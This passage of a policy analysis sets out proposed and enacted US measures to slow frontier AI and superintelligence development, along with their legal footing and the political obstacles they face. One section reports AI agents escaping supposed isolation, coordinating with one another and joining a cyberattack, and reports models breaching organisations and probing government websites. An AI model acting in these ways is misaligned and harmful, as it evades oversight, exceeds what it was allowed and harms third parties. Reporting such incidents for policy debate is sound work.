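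The MONITOR Act goes furthest because it would require companies to get approval before releasing any advanced model. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. A power to block models could cause real delays if the regulator used it often, and it could work somewhat like a risk ceiling. But requiring approval only at release would not affect research done with the model before then. A company expecting a six-month wait for approval could use the model during that time to build the next one.

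Testing may also get harder as models improve. Nat Purser works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers. She told AP in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and that their behaviour is getting harder to understand. A regulator that blocks only models it can show to be dangerous might therefore let more through over time, unless companies had to prove their models safe.

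### What is already law

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

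SB 53 requires the largest developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. This gives officials some warning about in-house systems, but it does not let them stop a company from using one.

New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois also has a law on frontier developers. The state laws call for disclosure, audits or testing, but none limits the pace of development. Alexander estimates that such rules would shorten the American lead by about three days.

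President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that created a voluntary process for companies to share frontier models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release.

The government may have more influence in practice than those orders suggest. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's pre-release approval system would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The accord that Trump and six chief executives signed in September adds internal and external auditors, but it is also voluntary.

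### Where each measure stands

Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, so the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could return with a clearer definition of automated research. The table is current as of December 2026.

| Measure | What it restricts or requires | In-house models and automated research | Who runs or enforces it | Status |
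| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bans superintelligence and its precursors, pauses advanced development, then requires approval | Covers both | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | In committee in both houses |
| Casar's "skinny bill" | Would ban recursive self-improvement | Aimed at automated research; details undecided | Undecided | Proposed for the next Congress |
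| Data Center Moratorium Act | Stops construction and upgrading of AI data centres | Covers neither directly | Only Congress could lift it | Referred to Senate committee |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before release | Approval comes only at release | New Commerce Department regulator | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Requires evaluations; government could block dangerous models | No general limit on research | New Commerce Department regulator | Discussion draft |
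| FRONTIER Act | As SAFE AI Act, but less prescriptive | No general limit on research | New Commerce Department regulator | Revised proposal |
| Great American AI Act | Provides for independent verification | Defines neither term | CAISI and independent verifiers have roles | Discussion draft |
| Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Requires testing and disclosure to government | May test in-house models; does not limit research | Department of Energy | Referred to Senate committee |
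| California SB 53 | Requires safety policies and incident reports | Requires reports on in-house risks; limits neither | Attorney general | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Requires safety policies and incident reports | Limits neither | Attorney general and new state office | Passed; in force from January 2027 |
| Illinois frontier law | Sets safety duties for frontier developers | Limits neither | State authorities | Enacted |
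| June 2026 executive order | Invites companies to share models before release | Limits neither | Federal government; voluntary | In force |

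## Would such a law survive in court and reach work done abroad?

The government would need legal authority to order a halt to frontier AI development. AI Futures thinks the government could impose one today with almost no preparation, which may be true of the auditing but is not clearly true of the legal authority. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War because neither the Constitution nor any statute authorised it. Three existing laws give a president some power over AI companies, but none clearly lets him stop their research.

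### What the president could do under existing law

The Defense Production Act lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4511(a), he can require companies to accept contracts and fill government orders first, and he can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he thinks necessary. The legal scholar Rozenshtein explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper in the Korean War but has barely used it since.

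An order to use 70% of compute for outside customers would resemble an allocation of services. A halt that left chips idle would be harder to describe that way, and companies would argue that Congress passed the Act to get more production for defence, not less. Rozenshtein was writing about a different demand, the Pentagon's threat in February 2026 to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions on military use. He thought the broad wording on allocation arguably favoured the government in that dispute, but that its case would weaken as its demands went further beyond priority access to existing products. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers under ambiguous statutes, and the Supreme Court had recently applied the doctrine to President Trump's emergency tariffs.

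The Act is more useful for gathering information. President Biden used its Title VII to make companies report on their training runs, and 50 U.S.C. § 4555 also allows inspections needed to administer the Act. But the maximum penalty for defying an allocation order is a year in prison and a $10,000 fine, and the fine is negligible for a large company. The Act was due to expire in September 2026. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes continued funding under it in October, but that does not prove that Congress renewed the compulsory powers.

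Export control law has heavier penalties, up to 20 years in prison, and the government has already used it to restrict a frontier model. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain technology abroad or releases it to a foreign national inside the United States. On 12 June 2026, the department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

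The order worked, but it may not have been legal. The Commerce Department relied on 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which covers emerging technologies, and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq, cites three opinions in which the department itself had concluded that remote access to software was not an export. A customer who sends a prompt to a model is also using it remotely, without receiving its weights.

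Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed. Skilled engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national the finished program as a deemed export. The legal-technology company Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026), but Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the court may never decide the question.

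Even if the order was legal, it did little to slow research. Anthropic's American staff could keep using the models, and chips that had served customers became available for other work. Requiring a minimum share of chips to serve customers, as AI Futures proposes, would have the opposite effect. Controlling the weights themselves would have a firmer legal basis and would slow research somewhat by excluding foreign staff. But Rozenshtein warns that the excluded staff could include the people needed to fix the safety problem.

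The third law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), lets a president block transactions after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. A foreign country or person must have some interest in the property involved, so the Act does not cover an American company doing research on its own chips. It also exempts "informational materials", and the First Amendment limits it further. SDNY Blog's *Judge Furman Permanently Enjoins Executive Order Penalizing Providing Services to Sanctioned Persons* describes a ruling against sanctions connected with the International Criminal Court. The government had promised not to punish protected speech, but the judge did not consider that sufficient.

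A general limit on domestic research therefore needs an act of Congress. Prison terms for forbidden training runs need one too, because breaking an agency's rule is a federal crime only if a statute makes it one. AI Futures thinks creating an agency that could compel audits may also require an act of Congress. A statute with clear criteria would also be safer in court than an order aimed at one company. In March, a judge blocked the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Slashdot's *Judge Blocks Pentagon's Effort To 'Punish' Anthropic With Supply Chain Risk Label*.

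### Free speech

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) treats the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s as having established that the government can control intangible code. But companies can also cite one of those lawsuits, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A developer could add that training a model means deciding what it will say, much as an editor decides what to publish. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, though several justices doubted how far that protection extends.

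The government would answer that it is regulating the use of machines. Under *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), it can restrict conduct that is partly expressive if it has an important reason unrelated to the message and restricts no more speech than necessary. In January 2025, the Supreme Court also deferred to the government on national security when it upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok. A limit on how many chips a company may use for capability research would probably survive, since it applies regardless of what the model outputs.

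A ban on publishing algorithms would be much more vulnerable in court, because it targets ideas. Barnett's suggestion that governments restrict research as well as training faces this problem. AI Futures' proposal to make companies publish their safety research raises the opposite problem, compelled speech. A court might accept the requirement as a safety disclosure, but making companies publish whole codebases demands much more of them than a warning label does.

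### Compensation for idle chips

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes. A company that bought chips to train models, relying on existing law, could argue that an order to leave them idle takes almost everything it paid for. If Alder's million chips cost $30,000 each and lasted five years, leaving half of them idle for a year would waste about $3 billion.

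The best precedent for the government is *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958). During the Second World War, officials closed gold mines so that miners would move to more essential work. The Supreme Court held that the owners were not entitled to compensation, because the government had neither occupied nor used the mines. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court also held that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking. These cases make a temporary halt fairly safe from takings claims. A minimum share for customers is safer still, because owners keep earning money from their chips.

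Requiring companies to admit auditors could also lead to takings claims. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court found a taking when California gave union organisers access to farms, but it made an exception for ordinary health and safety inspections. Congress could strengthen its legal position by making inspection a condition of a licence. A company that won a takings claim would normally receive compensation, and the law would stay in force, so these claims are more likely to raise the government's costs than to end the delay.

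### Vagueness and delegation

A criminal law must tell people what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down longer sentences for crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury, partly because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would expose engineers to 20 years in prison over systems with characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. Before training a model, an engineer often can't know what it will be able to do, and experts disagree about what leads to superintelligence.

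Prosecutors would reply that they must prove recklessness, and courts are more tolerant of vague wording when a crime requires that the defendant knew about the risk. The *Johnson* court also accepted that juries can judge how risky a defendant's actual conduct was. Even so, the bill's wording seems risky for a law with such long prison sentences. Congress could largely avoid the problem by tying crimes to numerical thresholds, such as 10^25 operations or a 5% share of compute, and letting companies ask the regulator for an advance ruling.

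The more Congress leaves to a regulator, the more companies can object that it has given away its power to make law. An agency that could halt an industry indefinitely and decide by itself when AI was safe would be vulnerable to that objection, especially before justices who want stricter limits on delegation. But the current test requires only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court kept that test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). In *Touby v. United States* (1991), it upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban new drugs to prevent an imminent hazard. A statute that named the danger, the permitted measures and the maximum length of a pause would have a strong defense against the delegation objection, and would also answer the major questions objection.

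A risk ceiling needs more care. Companies could object that private assessors were making law, so a public official should have to approve the final figure and be able to reject it. Courts would also interpret the statute themselves, because *Loper Bright* (2024) ended their deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

### Could a state act alone?

AI Futures thinks state enforcement might be enough for some of its proposals. California has the best chance because so many of the leading researchers work there. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although farmers in other states raised nearly all of those pigs. California could argue that it may likewise ban the sale of models developed too fast. It would have more trouble directly regulating chips in a Texas data centre, and a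 company could move its researchers to Texas too.

Federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, but an executive order cannot do so without authority from Congress. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the other means President Trump has tried. His December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light-touch national law that would override state laws. Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but could still pass something similar.

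A state law designed to influence China's behaviour could also be struck down for interfering with federal policy. The Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law against doing business with Burma on those grounds in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000). States have also been reluctant to adopt strong measures. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut models down, and CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained such a requirement.

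### A move to the Gulf or Canada

In *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, Zach Stein-Perlman thought it especially important to know whether the United States could make its rules apply abroad and whether a company could escape them by moving. He did not know the answers and asked readers who did to tell him.

Under the 70/25 rule for customers and safety, Alder had the equivalent of 100,000 chips for capability research, and that research ran at 45% of full speed. If Alder could rent another 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi or Quebec, its research would run at 63%. Under a complete halt at home, the foreign chips alone would allow 45%. Alder could therefore avoid much of the effect of a law that covered only data centres in the United States, without moving its headquarters or most of its staff.

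Congress can close this gap by covering all the compute that an American company owns, rents or controls, anywhere in the world. Courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, which it often does. For example, US law makes it a crime for American companies and citizens to bribe foreign officials anywhere in the world. To avoid the law, Alder would have to move its research to a truly foreign company, which would need chips, model weights, staff, data centres and money.

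The United States can most easily withhold new chips. Its foreign direct product rule (15 C.F.R. § 734.9) extends export controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology. Chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea depend on American machines and design software, so the rule can reach their products. In 2020, the US government used the rule to stop Taiwanese factories making advanced chips for Huawei. Rules from 2023 required a licence to send the best AI chips to the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, but generally not to Canada. The Commerce Department could change that by regulation.

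The new company could instead rent chips that are already abroad, such as the spare ones in South-East Asia, unless the Senate passes the House's Remote Access Security Act. Congress could also forbid American cloud companies to serve the new company in their data centres abroad. A Gulf-owned provider could ignore that ban, but it would risk losing its supply of new chips.

Alder would also want to take its model weights abroad. Sending them is much more clearly an export than answering a customer's prompt. No standing rule controls the export of weights, because the Trump administration rescinded the one that would have, but Commerce could demand a licence by letter on the day it heard of the plan. If the weights stayed behind, the new company would lose months training a model from scratch or starting from an open-weight one.

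Existing controls on people are narrower. The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department restrict what Americans do abroad in support of weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence. The department used such powers in 2022 against Americans working in China's advanced chip factories. Ordinary AI research abroad would not qualify, so Congress would have to add it. The law could then cover an American citizen working in Canada, but not a Canadian who had moved back there.

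Funding would be the smallest obstacle for a laboratory abroad. The Treasury's 2025 rules on investment abroad were aimed at China, and Gulf governments could pay for a laboratory without American investors. Congress could exert more influence by banning the sale in the United States of any model developed in breach of the limits, but a company that hoped to build superintelligence before it needed much revenue might accept losing those sales.

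Stein-Perlman's first question has a fairly clear answer. The United States can extend its rules to American companies and new advanced chips almost anywhere, but it needs new legislation to cover rented chips and most researchers. The second question has only a partial answer. A whole company would struggle to move quickly, particularly to the Gulf, where it would need licences for new chips. A small team with foreign passports and rented chips could keep working, but nobody has shown how much progress it could make.

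### People, open models and allies

Researchers who leave take knowledge that no licence can recover. Trade secret law forbids them to take code or confidential designs, but California does not enforce agreements that stop employees joining a competitor. A longer slowdown would give researchers more reason to leave, especially if companies could not let them do the work they cared about, and those most determined to build superintelligence might well leave first.

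Congress also cannot recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The export regulations exempt published software, an exception that reflects First Amendment values, according to Harvard Law Review. Congress could restrict how American companies use these models or try to stop future releases, though a ban on publishing weights would raise the free speech objection again. Foreign developers could still improve their copies. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition. They are right about models already released, but chip controls can still slow other countries' development of new ones.

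The United States would also need help from allied governments, especially Canada's. Canada might copy the law if Washington pressed it to, but it has forbidden companies to comply with the American embargo on Cuba, and the European Union has a similar law against some American sanctions. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, reported that the June order angered Europeans, and CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that excessive controls encourage other countries to develop alternatives.

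Allies sometimes follow American restrictions with their own. After the United States restricted sales of chip-making equipment to China in October 2022, Japan and the Netherlands introduced controls that took effect nine to eleven months later. If Canada or Britain took that long to copy an American halt, most of the year that AI Futures thinks the halt could last would already have passed.

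## What are the political obstacles?

Any general limit on AI research needs an act of Congress. A committee chair decides whether a bill gets a hearing and a vote, and then both chambers have to pass the same text. A simple majority is enough in the House of Representatives, but most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, because 41 senators can refuse to end debate. Overriding a presidential veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

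The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The 56 include two senators who caucus with the Democrats (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*). If every Democrat supported a bill, it would still need four Republican votes to end debate in the Senate. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House, if every member voted.

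### What Democrats want to pass

Democrats do not all want the same bill. The day after the election, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence as the party's "Day 1" agenda, and Casar replied "Yes!", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer instead named electricity costs from data centres among his priorities, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Lori Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models.

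Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, audits before release and mandatory incident reports. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* adds that Democrats disagree about licensing, liability, taxes and whether AI companies should need a federal charter, as banks do. Only Ansari and Casar are asking for something that would directly slow research, and they need one more Republican vote for each Democrat who votes against them.

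Democrats have not agreed on who should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, said in October that he would not rule out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who backed a joint House-Senate committee, lost the leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer has not said where he stands, according to Lau and colleagues.

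Congress's lack of AI expertise has been another obstacle. *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead* (Oliphant, 2026) suggested that the average member probably had little idea what was going on in AI. The new House, however, will include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado.

Congressional investigations don't need 60 votes or the president's signature. From January, Democratic chairs can summon executives and demand documents, and Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. House Democrats have already asked five companies to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them. Investigations could give Congress better evidence about automated research inside the companies, though they would not delay superintelligence by themselves.

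Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill that has to pass every year, such as the one that authorises defence spending. Trump vetoed that bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within days because large majorities in both parties wanted the rest of it. Audit requirements might pass this way, but Republicans would be more likely to vote against the bill if it halted frontier research.

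Some budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. They can contain taxes and spending but not rules that affect the budget only incidentally, so a ban on training would not qualify. A tax on research compute might qualify, but Trump could veto that too. Democratic leaders on the tax-writing committees already want to tax AI and data centres, though not to delay superintelligence.

House Republicans hope to pass a lighter bill before they lose their majority on 3 January. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that the bill would establish CAISI by statute and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. That is more than the $84 million minimum that Fist and colleagues want, so even this bill could help prepare for pacing. But it could also let Republicans argue that Congress has dealt with the matter.

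### Trump's veto and the White House accord

Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and he would very likely veto one that delayed superintelligence. On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in" (Common Dreams). Before the midterms he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). On election night he posted a picture of a red baseball cap with "VETO" on it (Associated Press, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*).

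Trump has told officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because he thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake. So when he wrote after the midterms that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", he may have meant only that he was in favour of AI. He might still accept a ban on systems that nobody could control, but he has objected to much weaker binding rules.

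One of Trump's reasons is China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said at the UN, and added that the United States was leading "by a lot" (Roll Call). AI Futures argues that a large lead gives a country room to slow down. Trump sees the lead as something to protect, and giving up any of it is hard to justify if the first country to build superintelligence really does win everything. But his argument assumes that the winner can control the superintelligence it builds, which is the main thing supporters of a delay doubt.

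Trump prefers what he calls "self-policing". On 29 September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) and Forbes' *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. If an auditor concluded that a company was automating its research dangerously fast, the company could still carry on.

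The accord gives undecided lawmakers a reason to wait and see whether it works. It could also make some legislation easier to pass, because companies that have publicly accepted outside auditors will find it harder to argue that auditors are unworkable. AP notes that the accord does not rule out future regulation. But none of its main provisions limits the speed of research, so making them all compulsory would not delay superintelligence by much.

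### Investment and share prices

Trump also believes AI drives the stock market. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That equals a little over 2% of American GDP, though it overstates the contribution to growth because the companies spend some of it abroad and on imported chips. Cutting this spending sharply would risk a recession, whether the president supported the cut or Congress overrode him.

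Technology shares fell heavily on 5 November, two days after the election. Business Today's *Tough regulations ahead?* reports that the fall wiped out trillions of dollars in market value and attributes it to fear of regulation. Claims Journal gives another cause, the worry that the companies' huge investments would not pay off, and nobody can say how much each contributed. *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026) reports that analysts still expected robust investment in 2027. They would be unlikely to expect this if they thought Congress was about to halt frontier development.

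The economic cost depends on the kind of law. A halt that left chips idle would remove much of the reason to buy more. A law that reserved a minimum share of computing power for customers would let companies keep earning money from their data centres, which makes AI Futures' 70/25 rule easier to defend to investors than a strict halt. But a fall in investment would also lengthen the delay, because companies would have fewer new chips, so the laws that delay superintelligence longest would also be the worst for investors.

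### What campaign money bought

Two rival networks of political committees spent at least $117 million between them on the midterms. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, spent at least $54 million. Its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Public First, which wants stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave it $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit associated with Public First, on condition that the money did not go to elections.

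Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. These results are weak evidence of either group's influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. In an analysis published just before the election, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told him this was because the industry had realised how unpopular it was. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, Leading the Future's explanation was that money has more effect in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates.

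The most expensive contest was a primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's RAISE Act, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Other lawmakers may conclude that writing an AI law is dangerous. But OpenAI's employees protested so strongly after the race that Brockman, who had already given Leading the Future $25 million, withdrew a planned gift of the same amount. In South Carolina, the group spent more than $4.1 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, who lost a seat her party had expected to keep.

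Politicians who benefit from a group's spending do not always support its positions either. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. Still, opponents of a law need much less influence than its supporters, because they only have to keep 41 senators or the president on their side. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that no AI regulation could pass without 60 votes in the Senate, and the group intends to keep spending in 2028.

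Public First, the network on the other side, was not campaigning for delay. Both networks promote AI and get their money largely from the technology industry, and Public First's success would bring Congress closer to requiring audits and transparency than to a halt. No comparable fund supports Sanders and Casar.

### Incidents and unlikely allies

The companies' own accidents did the most to strengthen the case for regulation. In its report on the July attack on Hugging Face, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude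 models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September the public learned that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

Those events made loss of control much easier to explain to voters, but they did not produce a law. In September some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*), but the Republican majority passed no restrictions before the election.

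In November, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN. The administration insisted they were unconnected, and there is no public proof that AI caused them, but Giella describes how they added to fear of AI-enabled attacks. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could create enough support to overcome Trump's opposition. He may be right, but a law passed in response to a crisis would come too late to prevent that crisis. Lawmakers in a hurry would also be more likely to restrict whatever had just gone wrong, such as hacking, than in-house research.

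Some AI company employees go further than the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and support the Sanders and Casar ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Scholz thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Such people are hard to dismiss as ignorant of the technology, but we can't infer from a few supporters what most of their colleagues think.

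The ban's supporters also have some contacts on the right. Sanders attended an AI conference in September alongside Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. Josh Hawley has proposed making developers liable for harm, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, helped draft the SAFE AI Act. This might be enough to find four Republican senators who would support testing or liability, but it is far from enough to find eleven who would support a halt, because people who distrust the same companies can want quite different laws.

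### Does public concern change votes?

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would harm society more than help it. When asked about AI and data centres together, 56% called them "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, including 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

Answers to that question don't show whether a voter is afraid of superintelligence or angry about an electricity bill. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, which shows that people act on the second concern. In a poll by AP-NORC and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. A politician could address these worries with cheaper power and stricter planning rules, without restricting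 AI research.

Other polls asked about regulation more generally. National Law Review cites an October survey in which 66% of registered voters wanted more of it. A Reuters poll published that month found that most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, reported that 81% of voters in its own polling wanted candidates who "support AI safety". Hardly anyone would say they were against safety, so the last figure is weak evidence of what people would give up for it. None of these results shows how many would accept a halt that lowered the value of their pensions or let China catch up.

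It is also unclear whether AI decided the election. Jeffries said the next morning, "We ran on affordability. We won on affordability" (Bangladesh Chronicle's *US midterm results*). The Associated Press attributes the result to high prices, the war with Iran and concern about corruption. Voters who tell pollsters that AI is a major factor can still choose a candidate because of petrol prices.

Public concern may still affect how lawmakers vote. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear angry voters more than pro-AI spending. This seems plausible for audits, which are popular and cost voters little, but less plausible for a halt, especially among Republicans who must win primaries in a party that Trump still leads. His losses in November could weaken his hold on them and, according to National Law Review, might prompt some Republicans to reconsider.

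### What the companies have agreed to

Several chief executives say they want the industry to slow down, but their support for a law is easy to overestimate. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

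Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised to slow down if its competitors did not. Evaluators could make a later limit enforceable, because they would see how a company used its compute, but their presence alone would not limit anything. Companies may also need the government's help to coordinate, because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. Congress could protect them by granting an exemption or by setting the limit itself.

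OpenAI called for mandatory national rules three days before Amodei's essay, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Such rules can require tests and reports without slowing anyone down. OpenAI's position is also in some tension with the donations its president, Brockman, has made to a group that wants light regulation, though the money is his and not OpenAI's.

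Unlike the others, Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). But the delay did nothing to postpone superintelligence if Meta kept improving the model in-house, and competitors were free to go ahead in the meantime.

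Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Building it anyway, which critics see as a contradiction, is consistent with that estimate if he believes that less careful companies would otherwise lead. The same belief gives him a reason to support a rule that binds everyone and to oppose one that binds only Anthropic. His three steps do not settle whether he would support a rule that binds every American company but no Chinese one.

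### Support for pacing is not support for a domestic halt

People in the technology industry who objected to Casar's domestic pause may still have supported pacing. An executive can sincerely want to slow down together with China and still lobby against a law that slows only the United States, and a senator counting votes for that law will treat the executive as an opponent.

Even groups that consider superintelligence extremely dangerous have reservations about the US acting alone. ControlAI, which campaigns for a worldwide prohibition, opposes a domestic ban on building data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour call such a ban "unilateral disarmament", because compute and existing AI systems are valuable for defence, science and the economy. They want agreements that take effect only when enough countries have joined, so that no country has to go first.

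But they also think it good for a country to ban superintelligence itself unilaterally, because a system that nobody can control threatens the country that builds it, so giving it up is no sacrifice. By this reasoning, ControlAI should like the permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill and dislike the parts that would pause advanced development and outlaw many current models. Those parts would cause most of the delay in the next few years, since a ban on the finished system alone would let companies advance to just short of superintelligence.

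Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was necessary. He has since urged Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act. The coalition for doing something about AI is therefore much larger than the coalition for a halt, and it shrinks as proposed laws come closer to causing a real delay.

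### Keeping the law in force

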